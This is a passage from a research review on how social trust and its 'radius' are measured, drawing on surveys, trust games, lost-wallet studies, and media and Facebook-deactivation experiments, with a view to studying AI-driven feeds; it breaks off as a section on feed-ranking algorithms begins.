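The explanation is that an experiment compares group averages, while reliability concerns differences between individuals. *The reliability paradox* describes the same conflict in cognitive tasks, where subtracting one score from another removes variation between people. This makes experiments less noisy, but error becomes a larger share of the variation that remains. If a feed narrowed everyone's radius by exactly the same amount, there would be no individual differences in the change to measure. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that the reliability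 of a change score can then be near zero or undefined even if the measurements are perfect. Overall even says that the lower reliability of difference scores should not worry anyone testing the effect of a treatment, although the reliability of the original scores still matters.

Unreliability is a serious problem when researchers use R to describe individuals. If hours of chatbot use correlate with the true radius at −0.30, a reliability of 0.6 shrinks the observed correlation to about −0.23, even if usage is measured perfectly. Identifying the users whose radius narrowed is even harder, because many apparent declines will come only from measurement error in the two scores.

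### Family trust at the top of the scale

Many people already give their family the highest possible rating, so the kind of narrowing shown in the fourth row of the table could go unnoticed.

The ceiling can also make a general loss of trust look like a narrowing of the radius. Suppose a feed lowers everyone's trust in everyone by 0.05, but half the respondents trust their family and friends so completely that they still choose the top answer. Measured in-group trust then falls by only 0.025 on average, and R moves from −0.35 to −0.375. I have found no simple correction for this.

 

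Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how many people gave the top answer at the start and repeating the analysis with only those who began below it. They should not select people by their later answers, because the system may have affected those. They should also avoid using family as the only in-group, because if trust in family hardly varies, R measures little more than trust in outsiders.

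### People who give every group the same answer

If 5% of users grow bored and start giving the same answer for every group, their R becomes 0 and the average R of all users rises by about 0.018. That rise is enough to hide a third of a true narrowing of 0.05.

Deleting these respondents is risky, since some people sincerely trust everyone equally. If the system made people careless, deletion would also leave the two groups no longer comparable. Publishing the result both with and without them is safer.

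A reverse-worded question can help identify careless answers. The KUSIV3 scale includes both "In general, people can be trusted" and "You can't rely on anyone these days", and someone who strongly agrees with both has probably not read them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies this idea to whole questionnaires by scoring the ordinary and reversed items separately and measuring the gap between the two scores.

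Careless answers can also be extreme. At least one person in Kammas and Sarantides's data reported complete trust in all five other groups and none in family. That person may have had a painful family history or may have misread the scale.

### How stable trust is in adults

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, suggest that adults' generalized trust fluctuates considerably between surveys but seldom changes permanently. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data*, analysed 183 items from the US General Social Survey, which had interviewed the same people three times. They reasoned that if someone's answer changed between the first two interviews because of a lasting change of mind, the third answer should resemble the second. If the change was an error or a passing mood, the first and second answers should predict the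 third equally well.

Answers to a question about abortion show how little lasting change there can be. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third, compared with about 129 expected by chance alone. On whether people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found some evidence of lasting change among younger adults but none among people over 30.

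Britain and Switzerland show a similar pattern. *How persistent is generalised trust?* (Dawson, 2019) found that changes in trust in Britain were temporary, and people tended to return to their long-term level. *Trust in Time* (Saaranen, 2025) found that an exceptionally large share of Swiss respondents reported less trust in spring 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that most soon regained it. Some of the drop may have come from the question's wording, since being careful around other people meant something different that spring.

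Young people's trust changes more easily than adults' trust. In the Swiss data, trust fell substantially in the early teens and never fully returned to its level at age 14. Unemployment in youth, unlike unemployment in adulthood, did lasting damage to trust, and the damage grew with the number and length of the spells. An experiment that finds no effect on adults is therefore weak evidence about teenagers.

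The main risk in a short study is mistaking a temporary dip in trust for a lasting change. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a survey on the last day of a four-week experiment, so they need at least one more survey after participants have stopped using the system. Even a temporary effect could matter in ordinary life, because people open their feeds every day and may never stop for long enough for their trust to recover.

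The panel evidence doesn't rule out an effect of AI on adults, either. Kiley and Vaisey's model absorbs any shift that the whole population shares, so it wouldn't detect the effect of a feed that lowered everyone's trust by the same amount. These studies also rely on questions about people in general. Someone whose answer stays at 6 out of 10 for a decade could have come to trust friends more and foreigners less.

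## Testing survey answers against behaviour

Respondents risk nothing by telling an interviewer that most people can be trusted. They may want to sound kind, or may not know how they would act if they had something to lose. Researchers therefore compare survey answers with people's decisions about real money, most often in the trust game.

### The trust game

Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, trace the standard version to an experiment that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995. Two people who don't know each other play once:

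1. The experimenter gives the sender $10, and the sender decides how much of it to pass to the recipient.
2. The experimenter triples that amount. If the sender passes $6, the recipient gets $18.
3. The recipient decides how much to return. Returning $9 leaves the sender with $13 and the recipient with $9. Returning nothing leaves the sender with only $4 and the recipient with $18.

*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) analysed games played by 7,236 people in six rich countries. Senders passed on 60% of their stake on average, and recipients returned 34% of the money they had available. If recipients cared only about money, they would return nothing, and senders who foresaw this would keep their $10.

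In trust games, researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. This works for social trust only if both players are people, because when an AI decides for a player, the amount sent partly reflects trust in software.

Small changes in wording can alter the results of a trust game. In one experiment, players trusted more when the instructions called the others "partners" rather than "opponents". In another, Maasai players sent and returned less when the experimenter described the game with their word for a gift to someone in need. A study that repeats the game over several months therefore has to keep the wording the same.

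### Partners from different groups

The basic game measures trust in an anonymous stranger. To measure the radius of trust, experimenters tell the sender which group the partner belongs to. In *Preferences, trust, and performance in youth business groups*, each person decided how much of 30 Ethiopian birr to risk on an unknown member of their own group, and how much on an unknown member of another group in the same district. The researchers then paid out one of the two games, drawn at random, so participants had a reason to take both decisions seriously.

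The radius is the amount sent to the out-group minus the amount sent to the in-group. *Playing nice in the sandbox* divided 344 players into groups according to their taste in paintings. Average trust was 0.573 towards the in-group and 0.455 towards the out-group, for a radius of about −0.12. Before the division, the same players' average trust in an unspecified partner was 0.559, so most of the gap seems to come from lower trust in the out-group. But the game with the unspecified partner always came first, and practice may have changed how people played.

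If preferring one painter to another can produce a gap, then naming the groups probably creates some of the gap that the game measures. In a randomized experiment on AI, this affects both users and non-users, so it matters more for the size of the radius than for the difference between users and non-users.

### Separating trust from generosity

A sender might pass on money out of kindness, without expecting any of it back. The economist James Cox tested this by giving some senders the same choice, with the money still tripled, but telling them the recipient could not return anything. They gave $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the trust game. The hope of getting something back can explain only the $2.34 difference.

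Generosity can also distort the measured radius of trust, because people may be more generous to their own group. Suppose senders in a trust game pass $7 to the in-group and $5 to the out-group, but give $5 and $3 when the recipient can't send anything back. Subtracting these gifts leaves $2 for each group, so the senders trust both groups equally, even though the trust game alone would show a $2 gap.

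A full measure therefore needs four decisions from each person: a trust game and a giving task for each of the two groups. The result combines the random error in all four decisions, and the order of the tasks may also affect what people decide.

Researchers can also ask senders how much they expect to get back. If trust is an expectation, their answer measures trust more directly than the amount they send. Kovacs and colleagues found that generosity in a giving task explained 12.5% of the variation in the amount sent, while expected returns explained 6.6%. An earlier study of students, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, found that expectations explained most of the variation. Kovacs and colleagues' six-country sample is much larger and more representative, but they asked about expectations for only one amount and offered no reward for accuracy, which may have made expectations look less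 important than they are.

### Whether survey answers predict the amount sent

The best-known doubts about the standard trust question come from *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000), which surveyed Harvard students and had 196 of them play a trust game three to four weeks later. Each sender had $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever the sender gave to a partner. Senders who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than those who had chosen the cautious answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

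But the survey did predict who would be trustworthy. An index of the standard question and the questions about fairness and helpfulness correlated at 0.34 with the money that recipients returned. This may be because people judge others by themselves, so honest people expect honesty.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful link between survey answers and trust. It had fewer than 100 senders, and the standard error of the 22-cent difference was $1.02, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −$1.80 to $2.20. Also, 71% of senders passed on the full $15, which left little variation for survey answers to predict.

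Questions about strangers predicted behaviour better. Students who disagreed with the statement "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. Glaeser and colleagues tried 12 measures of attitudes, so one or two could have predicted the amount sent by chance. However, the questions about strangers predicted the amount sent between strangers and not between friends, as a measure of trust in strangers should.

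Later studies had mixed results. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi list several that also found no link between answers to the standard question and the amount sent, including one with a representative British sample. They list others in Germany and the Netherlands in which answers to survey questions did predict the amount. In the largest test, Kovacs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 across the five countries where the question was asked. *Trusting the trust game* also found a positive link among 1,052 people in the UK, and the link remained after accounting for generosity.

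The link is therefore probably real but weak. With a correlation of 0.13, someone whose survey answer is one standard deviation more trusting sends only about 0.4 units more out of 10. Some of the weakness must come from random error, since the comparison uses only one answer and one decision. Questions about strangers may still predict behaviour better than questions about "most people". In *The emergence of trust under conditions of distrust*, a small exploratory study, people who favoured caution with strangers made fewer trusting moves in a game, whereas the "most people" item predicted nothing.

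In research on AI, a change in survey answers is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, and a game that shows no effect does not refute the survey.

### Favouring compatriots

Experiments in many countries have found that people favour partners of their own nationality. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017) used the trust game with partners from the in-group, an out-group or an unknown group, and found that people trusted in-group partners more.

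Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, ran a larger experiment with 18,411 people. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player decides how much of 10 units to give the other, and the experimenter doubles each gift. Participants gave compatriots 0.22 standard deviations more than they gave foreigners and people of unstated nationality. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations. It reflected favour towards compatriots more than hostility towards foreigners. Most of the decisions involved hypothetical money, but real payments in three of the nations did not change the favouritism.

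The level of cooperation varied more between nations than favouritism did. Participants gave away 34% of their units in Japan and 49% in Bolivia. This fits the distinction between the level of trust and its radius, although giving in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the trust game, reflects generosity as well as trust.

The games don't reproduce the differences in radius that surveys find. Delhey, Newton and Welzel found a narrow radius in Confucian countries, but in the games favouritism was below average in Japan and Hong Kong and above average in China. Kammas and Sarantides found a narrower radius in societies with a history of infectious disease, but neither cross-country experiment found stronger favouritism in those societies.

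Both sets of results could be right, because the survey and the games compare different groups of people. The in-group in the World Values Survey is family, neighbours and acquaintances, while in the games it is anonymous compatriots, whom a survey respondent would count as strangers. A game between compatriots and foreigners therefore cannot show whether people have narrowed their trust to family and friends. Testing that requires letting participants play with people they know, as Glaeser and colleagues did. In their game, trust generally rose with the number of friends a pair had in common and how long they had known each other.

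Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, make a related criticism. Trust games almost always involve a single meeting with an anonymous stranger. In societies where people build trust through lasting relationships, low sending may mean only that the game leaves out the circumstances in which they would trust. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.)

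### Trust in daily life

Experience sampling measures trust outside the laboratory by contacting people at random moments and asking what has just happened. In *Trust in Everyday Life*, Weiss, Michels and colleagues (2020) sent 427 people in Germany five text messages a day for five days. Each time, participants reported whether they had interacted with anyone in the previous 45 minutes and, if so, how much they had trusted that person. They described more than 4,500 interactions.

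Average trust was high, at 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 4, and lowest towards strangers. About 63% of the variation depended on who the other person was, and only 16% on stable differences between participants. Participants trusted people more if they felt close to them or saw them as warm, competent and moral. Trust did not depend on whether they had communicated in person or through some other medium. That is mildly reassuring about online contact, but most of the interactions were with people the participants already knew, and the study predates widespread use of chatbots.

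Participants who had scored higher on general trust beforehand reported slightly more trust in both close and distant people in daily life. General distrust, which Weiss and colleagues measured separately, had no clear relationship with average daily trust. But more distrustful participants trusted close people more, and distant people less, than others did. Averaging across close and distant people hid this narrower radius of trust. The analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated.

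Some of the participants also played a trust game in which they could keep €5 or send all of it to a stranger. Their choice predicted their trust in people they were not close to, such as strangers, professional contacts and superiors, but not their average trust in daily life. The game therefore seems to measure trust in such people reasonably well and trust in friends poorly.

Experience sampling would be attractive for a study of AI because it could record changes during an ordinary week, but only 5.5% of the interactions involved strangers, or fewer than one per participant over the five days. A study of the radius of trust would need to run much longer or specifically ask people to report encounters with strangers. It should also include a behavioural measure, since the daily ratings are still self-reports.

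### Behaviour towards ethnic out-groups

Many studies of ethnic diversity use the standard question to measure trust in other ethnic groups. In *Generalized Trust Radius In And Out Of The Lab*, the sociologist Wahideh Achbari tests whether it measures that. She uses much the same logic as Delhey, Newton and Welzel, but looks at how closely people's answers match their attitudes and behaviour towards ethnic in-groups and out-groups.

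Achbari measured behaviour with a trust game and by how far participants sat from a member of another group. She also used an Implicit Association Test, which infers prejudice from how quickly people pair words or pictures. Two laboratory experiments and an online one produced 668 responses, according to CORDIS's *The radius of Generalized Trust among different educational groups*, the European Union's report on the project. Generalized trust was more weakly related than expected to behaviour and to attitudes towards either group.

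These findings are not conclusive, because they come from a project report and partly from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. But they give researchers another reason not to treat a fall in trust on the standard question as a fall in trust across ethnic lines. Participants also sent less money to the out-group when they took the implicit test before the trust game, perhaps because the test had made them think about race. An experiment on AI that began with questions about prejudice could therefore cause part of the narrowing it was designed to measure.

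### Lost wallets

The trust game measures trustworthiness among people who know they are in an experiment. Lost-wallet studies avoid that problem because the people handed the wallets don't know they are being studied. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. Smithsonian Magazine's *People are surprisingly honest about returning lost wallets* describes how an assistant would walk into a bank, hotel, museum or similar place, tell an employee that the wallet had been lying in the street, and leave in a hurry. The researchers then recorded whether anyone contacted the owner.

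Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, according to Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows*. The researchers also tried a larger sum in the United States, Britain and Poland. WGBH's *What dropping 17,000 wallets around the globe can teach us about honesty* (2019) gives the rates there as 46% with no money, 61% with about $13 and 72% with nearly $100.

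Neither members of the public nor professional economists predicted this pattern. They were too pessimistic, expecting larger sums to make people less honest. The experiment is a limited measure of strangers' trustworthiness because the employees were at work, where they may have had rules to follow. A passer-by who found the same wallet in an empty street might behave differently.

Surveys often ask about a lost wallet too. *The Social Learning-Generosity (SL-Gen) Task* asked participants whether a stranger who found their wallet would return it with its contents. A yes-or-no answer is hard to compare with a return rate, so it would be better to ask how many wallets out of 100 would come back.

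The trust game lets researchers directly compare how trustworthy people expect others to be with how others behave. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a version in which the recipient either splits the money equally or keeps it all. About 75% of recipients split it, and people typically underestimate this share by 20% to 30%.

However, the gap may depend on how researchers ask. In the six-country study by Kovacs and colleagues, people expected to get back 9 units on average if they sent 5. This was close to the 9.25 units that recipients said they would return (37% of the 25 they would then have). The participants had just decided how much they themselves would return, which may have helped them guess.

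### When less trust is warranted

Comparing expected with actual honesty raises the main objection to studying whether AI narrows the radius of trust. The objection is that less trust may do no harm if other people have become less trustworthy, or if many of the accounts a person meets online are fake. Someone who stops answering strangers' messages after a wave of AI-written scams may have correctly learned to trust them less. If so, a researcher who counted the change as damage would be treating gullibility as desirable.

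The reply is to measure how accurate people's expectations are as well as how much they trust. Suppose that people at first expect 60 strangers out of 100 to return a wallet, and that after two months on a platform they expect only 50:

| | Expected returns | Actual returns | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| Later, strangers as honest as before | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| Later, strangers somewhat less honest | 50 | 65 | −15 |
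| Later, strangers much less honest | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Trust falls by 10 points in all three later cases. It becomes less accurate only if strangers are as honest as before, and in the last case it matches their honesty exactly.

Researchers should make the same comparison for in-groups, because some of the gap in trust between in-groups and out-groups may be warranted. In the Harvard experiment, recipients returned less money to partners of a different race or nationality. Of the 12 recipients who returned nothing, 11 had a partner of a different race. A sender who expected less from such a partner would have been right on average. The mistaken part of the trust gap is therefore the gap in expectations minus the gap in actual behaviour.

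An AI system can do harm even when the distrust it causes is accurate. If a system makes fraud easy, people are right to trust strangers less, but the system has still made cooperation harder. Distrust can also become self-fulfilling, because people who feel distrusted may see little reason to behave well.

Mistaken distrust is also hard to unlearn, because people who refuse to deal with someone rarely find out that the person was honest. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched 56 videos of potential partners and decided whether to trust each one. Participants who learned how every partner had behaved stopped underestimating the partners' honesty, while those who learned only about the partners they had trusted remained too pessimistic.

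Researchers need to measure beliefs about fake accounts separately from trust in people. If 30 accounts out of 100 are bots and 75% of real people are honest, only about 53 of the 100 accounts belong to an honest person. A user who lowers her estimate from 75 to 53 because she has learned about the bots has not lost any trust in people. Researchers can ask users how many accounts belong to real people, and how many of those people would behave honestly.

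Researchers can then test whether caution online spreads to people met in person. After the experiment, users and non-users would each play trust games with an unverified account, an online partner confirmed to be a real person, and a stranger in the same room. They would also say how much they expected each partner to return. If users were warier only of the unverified account, their caution might be entirely sensible. If they also expected less from the stranger in the room, even though such strangers returned as much as before, the system would have made them distrust people without good reason.

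## What television, the internet and social media have done to trust

Researchers have debated for decades whether television destroys trust, and more recently whether broadband and Facebook do. Their results suggest that a new medium usually has a small effect on trust, and that the direction of the effect depends on the place and on what people would otherwise be doing. Most of the studies measured only generalized trust, so they can show a fall in the level of trust but seldom a narrowing of its radius.

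### Television and the "mean world"

The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in the mid-1990s that television had eroded social trust in the United States, which had fallen by about a third since 1972. The main divide was between generations. Between 50% and 60% of Americans born in the early 1920s trusted other people, compared with about 25% of those born in the late 1960s. The older generation was the last to grow up without television, which about 10% of American homes had in 1950 and 90% had by 1959.

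Putnam also found that, among people of similar age, education and income, those who watched more television trusted others less, while those who read more newspapers trusted others more. He estimated that the growth in viewing might account for a quarter to a half of the decline in social capital, which for him included membership of clubs and associations as well as trust. His evidence that television was the cause came mainly from a study of three Canadian towns, where people took part in fewer community activities after television arrived. That study supports his claim about participation more than his claim about trust.

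One of his explanations was that television keeps people at home. Another was that heavy viewers overestimate crime and come to think badly of human nature, which the communication scholar George Gerbner had called the "mean world" syndrome. Gerbner's index of it combines the standard trust question with the questions about fairness and helpfulness, so it measures generalized trust.

The typical correlation between television viewing and people's beliefs about the world is well established because so many researchers have measured it. Morgan and Shanahan averaged the first 20 years of this research and found a correlation of 0.09. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 estimates from 406 samples and found 0.107. Both averages cover beliefs about crime and other subjects as well as trust.

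If a correlation of 0.1 holds for trust, someone who watches one SD more television than average is about 0.1 SD less trusting, and viewing accounts for about 1% of the differences in trust between people. Even 0.1 may be too high, because Hermann and colleagues found larger correlations in smaller samples, which often happens when small studies get published only if they find an effect.

In *Social Capital, Television, and the "Mean World"* (1998), the political scientist Eric Uslaner replied to Putnam that trust depends on how optimistic people are about the future, and that television viewing made no difference once he controlled for optimism. If he is right, pessimists both distrust other people and watch a lot of television. But television might itself make people pessimistic, so controlling for optimism would hide a real effect. In a later survey of 1,800 people aged 14 to 22, those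 who watched more television were still less trusting after the researchers controlled for pessimism. None of these surveys can establish whether the viewing or the distrust came first.

### Signal reception in Indonesian villages

A better test needs differences in viewing that the viewers did not choose. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, found them on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block television signals to some villages but not others in the same district. He compared more than 600 villages and checked that those with good and bad reception had been broadly similar before private television arrived. With each extra channel, people spent about seven more minutes a day watching television and about seven more listening to radio. Villages with good television reception usually have good radio reception too, so Olken could not separate their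 effects.

He asked a yes-or-no version of the standard trust question about several groups of people, so his study is unusually informative about the radius of trust.

| Who is trusted | Share of villagers who trusted them | Change per extra channel (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the same neighbourhood | 71% | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| People in the same village | 52% | −5.3 | 1.6 |
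| People in general | 25% | −3.6 | 1.0 |
| The village head | 71% | −4.0 | 1.6 |
| The government | 55% | −3.6 | 1.5 |

Trust in neighbours, the survey's closest measure of in-group trust, hardly changed, while trust in people in general and in other villagers fell. Trust in people in general fell by 2.4 points more than trust in neighbours, which suggests a narrowing, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 1.8 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Trust in the village head and the government also fell, as it would if people had become less trusting overall.

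The estimates are also so large that they are hard to believe. Villagers spent an average of 180 minutes a day on television and radio. If every 14 minutes lowered the share who trusted people in general by 3.6 points, then without either medium about 70% would have done so, instead of 25%. The effect may depend more on what the extra channels show than on how long people watch, or the villages may have differed in some way that Olken did not measure. He also studied the spread of private television across Indonesia after 1993 and again found that it reduced participation in social groups, but that comparison had no data on trust.

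Lower trust did not obviously make the villages worse run. In villages with better reception, fewer people attended the meetings held to oversee a local road-building project, but no more of the project's money went missing than elsewhere.

### Broadband rollout and internet speed

Economists have studied broadband in a similar way. On an old telephone line, the connection slows with distance from the local exchange, and few people chose their homes with that in mind. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) used these distances to study the UK from 1997 to 2017. Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange, and so having faster internet, reduced the likelihood of taking part in civic organizations by 4.7%. This finding is about participation, which can fall without a fall in trust.

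Other studies of broadband found the opposite, or an effect that faded. *Online networks destroy social trust* (Sabatini and Sarracino, 2014) reviews several. In one, people with broadband at home visited friends more often, and their children took up more activities outside school. In Germany, broadband seems to have raised voter turnout. In Italy, turnout in national elections fell after broadband arrived but had largely recovered by 2013. A researcher who measured a new technology's effects only in its first few years could therefore mistake a period of adjustment for a permanent change.

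*Internet use, social media, and wellbeing* (Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, describes a 2023 systematic review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues. The review found that social media use was consistently associated with lower social trust, but that broadband had no effect on it. The people who use social media most may have been less trusting to begin with, which would explain the difference.

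Sabatini and Sarracino tried to rule that out in later work on Italy. They found that social networking lowered trust in neighbours, in strangers and in the police. Because trust fell in neighbours as well as strangers, this may be a fall in the level of trust without any narrowing of its radius. To separate cause from effect, they used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how much people use a technology but should not affect their trust in any other way. In the simplest case, the calculation is

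effect of use on trust = effect of broadband on trust / effect of broadband on use

If broadband leads people to spend an extra half hour a day on social networks, and their trust falls by 0.05 points, the estimated effect of social networks is −0.1 points per daily hour of use. This estimate is correct only if broadband affects trust through social networks alone. But people also use broadband for films, news, shopping and work, and the estimate would include any effect these had on trust.

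The formula also shows that the Italian result is hard to reconcile with the review. If broadband has no effect on trust, the top of the fraction is zero, and so is the estimated effect of social networking. Either Italy was unusual or one of the two findings is wrong.

### Falling trust among young Europeans

Ozkok and colleagues also analysed European Social Survey responses from nearly 200,000 people in 30 countries between 2016 and 2024. They compared answers from 2016–19 and 2020–24 to the standard trust question, which uses a scale from 0 to 10 and measures only generalized trust.

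Trust in people fell in every generation, sex and region examined. It fell most among Gen Z, people born in 1997 or later, and especially among Gen Z women. Gen Z also had the largest increase in time spent online, which is consistent with the internet contributing to the decline but doesn't prove it.

The chapter's main statistical analysis does not test that explanation. It estimates how internet use affects wellbeing, measured as the average of happiness and life satisfaction, using regional internet speeds as an instrument. An ordinary regression showed no relationship between internet use and wellbeing. With the instrument, each extra hour online per day lowered wellbeing by 0.09 points out of 10. The effect was most harmful for Gen Z and slightly positive for Baby Boomers. The analysis includes trust only as one influence on wellbeing.

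Ozkok and colleagues ran a smaller analysis with trust as the outcome. When presenting the estimates, they write that internet use significantly raised trust in people, but in their conclusions they write that it lowered trust. The analysis can't be used as evidence until they correct one of these statements.

All their estimates based on internet speed have a further problem. The regressions adjust for permanent differences between countries, but the chapter mentions no similar adjustment for differences between years. Internet speeds rose everywhere, so the estimated effect of the internet could include the effects of anything else that changed over the same period.

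One finding is that extra time online improved people's wellbeing when fewer than half of those of their age, sex and country used social media, but reduced it when more than 90% did. If trust behaves the same way, the harm depends partly on how many other people use social media, and an experiment that changes one person's feed at a time would miss that part.

Some of the fall among Gen Z may reflect age. The survey has different respondents in each round, and members of Gen Z were at most about 22 in the first period but up to 27 in the second. Saaranen found that trust declined during the teenage years in Switzerland, so a generation that was partly still at school in 2016 could have become less trusting just by growing up. Comparing 20-year-olds in 2018 with 20-year-olds in 2023 would avoid this problem.

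### The pandemic and the switch to questionnaires

The second period also included the COVID-19 pandemic and a change in how some countries ran the survey. According to the European Social Survey's *Face-to-face and self-completion modes* (2023), nine countries, including Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden, could not send out interviewers for round 10 and used web and paper questionnaires instead. Fieldwork for that round ran from September 2020 to August 2022.

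Switching from interviewers to self-completed questionnaires can substantially change measured trust. Lugtig (2024), in *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10*, found that average trust fell by 0.51 points, from about 5.0 to 4.5, in the eight countries that switched and had data for both rounds. It fell by only 0.06 in 20 countries that kept their interviewers. Many more people chose 0, the least trusting answer, when they filled in the questionnaire themselves, perhaps because they were reluctant to sound so suspicious in front of an interviewer. The fall in the switching countries was 0.19 SD, which would be a notable effect if a news feed had caused it.

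The figures from the other 20 countries also suggest that the pandemic had little effect on average trust. If it had made Europeans much less trusting, trust should have fallen in those countries too. It could still have affected young people, whose answers make up only a small part of a national average.

Less trusting people may also have been more willing to fill in a form than to let an interviewer into their home. Two randomized experiments reported by Lugtig (2024) in *ESS round 10 mode experiments in Great Britain and Finland* make this unlikely to be the main reason. Survey staff assigned people to either an interviewer or a questionnaire, and Lugtig matched respondents from the two groups on age, sex, education and four other characteristics. Across 105 questions, matching removed only about 7% of the average difference between the methods, although the share for trust could be higher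 or lower. In Germany, Schanze, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany*, also found that the switch made little difference to how well the sample represented the population. Most of the drop in trust probably came from similar people answering differently on a form than they would to an interviewer.

The switch's effect on the World Happiness Report's figures depends on which responses Ozkok and colleagues used. They don't mention the switch, and they cite only one data file for round 10, although the European Social Survey released the interviews and the questionnaires in separate files. If they used only the interviews, the switch cannot explain the fall in trust, but the later period would contain fewer people from the nine countries, which could change the averages in other ways. If they used both, the switch would have lowered average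 trust in the later period by roughly 0.06 points, assuming every country and round counted equally. That is too little to explain a large fall among young women, unless the switch affected them far more than others.

Researchers who use this survey to study AI will face the same problem. Under the plan in the European Social Survey's *Modes of Data Collection*, interviewers will question half of each country's sample in round 12 (2025–26) while the other half fill in a questionnaire themselves, and round 13 (2027–28) will use only questionnaires. Europeans could therefore appear to lose trust in strangers just as chatbots become common, even if nobody's trust has changed. Researchers should be able to estimate the effect of the switch, and correct for it, by comparing the two halves of the round 12 samples.

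### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

Randomized experiments avoid many of these problems. Researchers typically pay some volunteers to stay off a platform and compare them with others who use it as usual. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021) used this design in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Nejla Ašimović and colleagues had some volunteers deactivate Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when ethnic tensions are especially prominent.

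People who left Facebook reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Offline contact probably explains this, since the negative effect came mainly from people with few offline contacts in other ethnic groups. In a town where nearly everyone has the same ethnicity, Facebook may be one of the few places to encounter ordinary people from another group. Someone who leaves it spends more time with her own group, and in a week of commemoration their conversations might be more hostile than her feed. In a mixed town, she would still meet people from other groups at work or in shops.

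An American experiment gives some support to the idea that people turn to their in-group when they leave Facebook. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) reports that people who were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone.

In *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* (2023), Ašimović and colleagues repeated the Bosnian experiment in Cyprus, another ethnically divided country, and found no clear overall effect on attitudes to other ethnic groups. But among the participants studied in 2021, the effect depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline networks were, as it had in Bosnia. A result from only part of a sample is weak evidence, though the researchers had a specific reason to look for this one.

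Both experiments measured regard for ethnic out-groups, which is related to out-group trust but broader.

Leaving a platform can also change what people see without changing their attitudes. In an experiment before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, people who cut down on potential sources of misinformation on WhatsApp remembered fewer false rumours, but their political polarization and wellbeing did not change significantly, according to the abstract in *Deactivation Experiment*, a list of studies from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. The abstract reports no measure of trust.

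None of these experiments can isolate the effect of a feed-ranking algorithm. Someone who leaves Facebook loses the algorithm, but also her friends' messages, her groups and much of her news. Experiments that change the feed while people keep using the platform are better suited to measuring the algorithm's effect.

The Bosnian result also suggests that a feed's apparent effect depends on what the comparison group does instead. The same feed can look harmful compared with an afternoon in a mixed café, but beneficial compared with an afternoon among people who all resent the same neighbours. A study of AI therefore needs to record how people in the comparison group spend their time and whom they meet.

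### The 23-country experiment on reducing social media use

*Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger planned experiment that should show how far such results vary between countries. The researchers intend to recruit more than 8,000 people in 23 countries and test the effects of reducing social media screen time for two weeks. The main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups, and wellbeing. The researchers will also test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality or level of democracy.

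The journal *Nature* reviewed the plan and accepted it in principle before the main data collection began, which protects the study against journals' preference for striking results. Rathje and colleagues have withheld the results of their pilot experiments, which involved 894 people in the United States, the UK and Brazil, because they want academics and the public to predict the outcome of the full study. They scheduled data collection to continue throughout 2026, followed by a second review at *Nature*.

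Trust is not one of the project's four main outcomes. *Testing the causal impact of social media around the globe*, a page from the AXA Research Fund, which helps fund the project, includes trust in a broader list of outcomes but does not specify who is trusted. Of the main outcomes, attitudes between groups come closest to out-group trust.

With 8,000 participants, the experiment should detect a small average effect across all the countries, but its estimates for individual countries will be much less precise. If each country has about 350 participants and half of them reduce their use, the standard error for a single country is about 0.11 SD, compared with about 0.02 SD for the whole sample. Some countries will therefore appear to benefit and others to be harmed just by chance. Two weeks of lighter use may also reveal little about the effects of years of heavy use, since quitting a platform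 doesn't simply reverse the effects of joining it.

The three national characteristics that Rathje and colleagues chose do not include how much people from different groups meet offline, which seemed to matter most in Bosnia. The team plans to make its data public, so other researchers could examine offline contact if the survey asked participants whom they meet.

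## What experiments with feed-ranking algorithms have found

Platforms such as Facebook and X rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, share, reply or keep watching. This kind of ranking could narrow the radius of trust in four steps:

1. Hostile posts about another group draw reactions.
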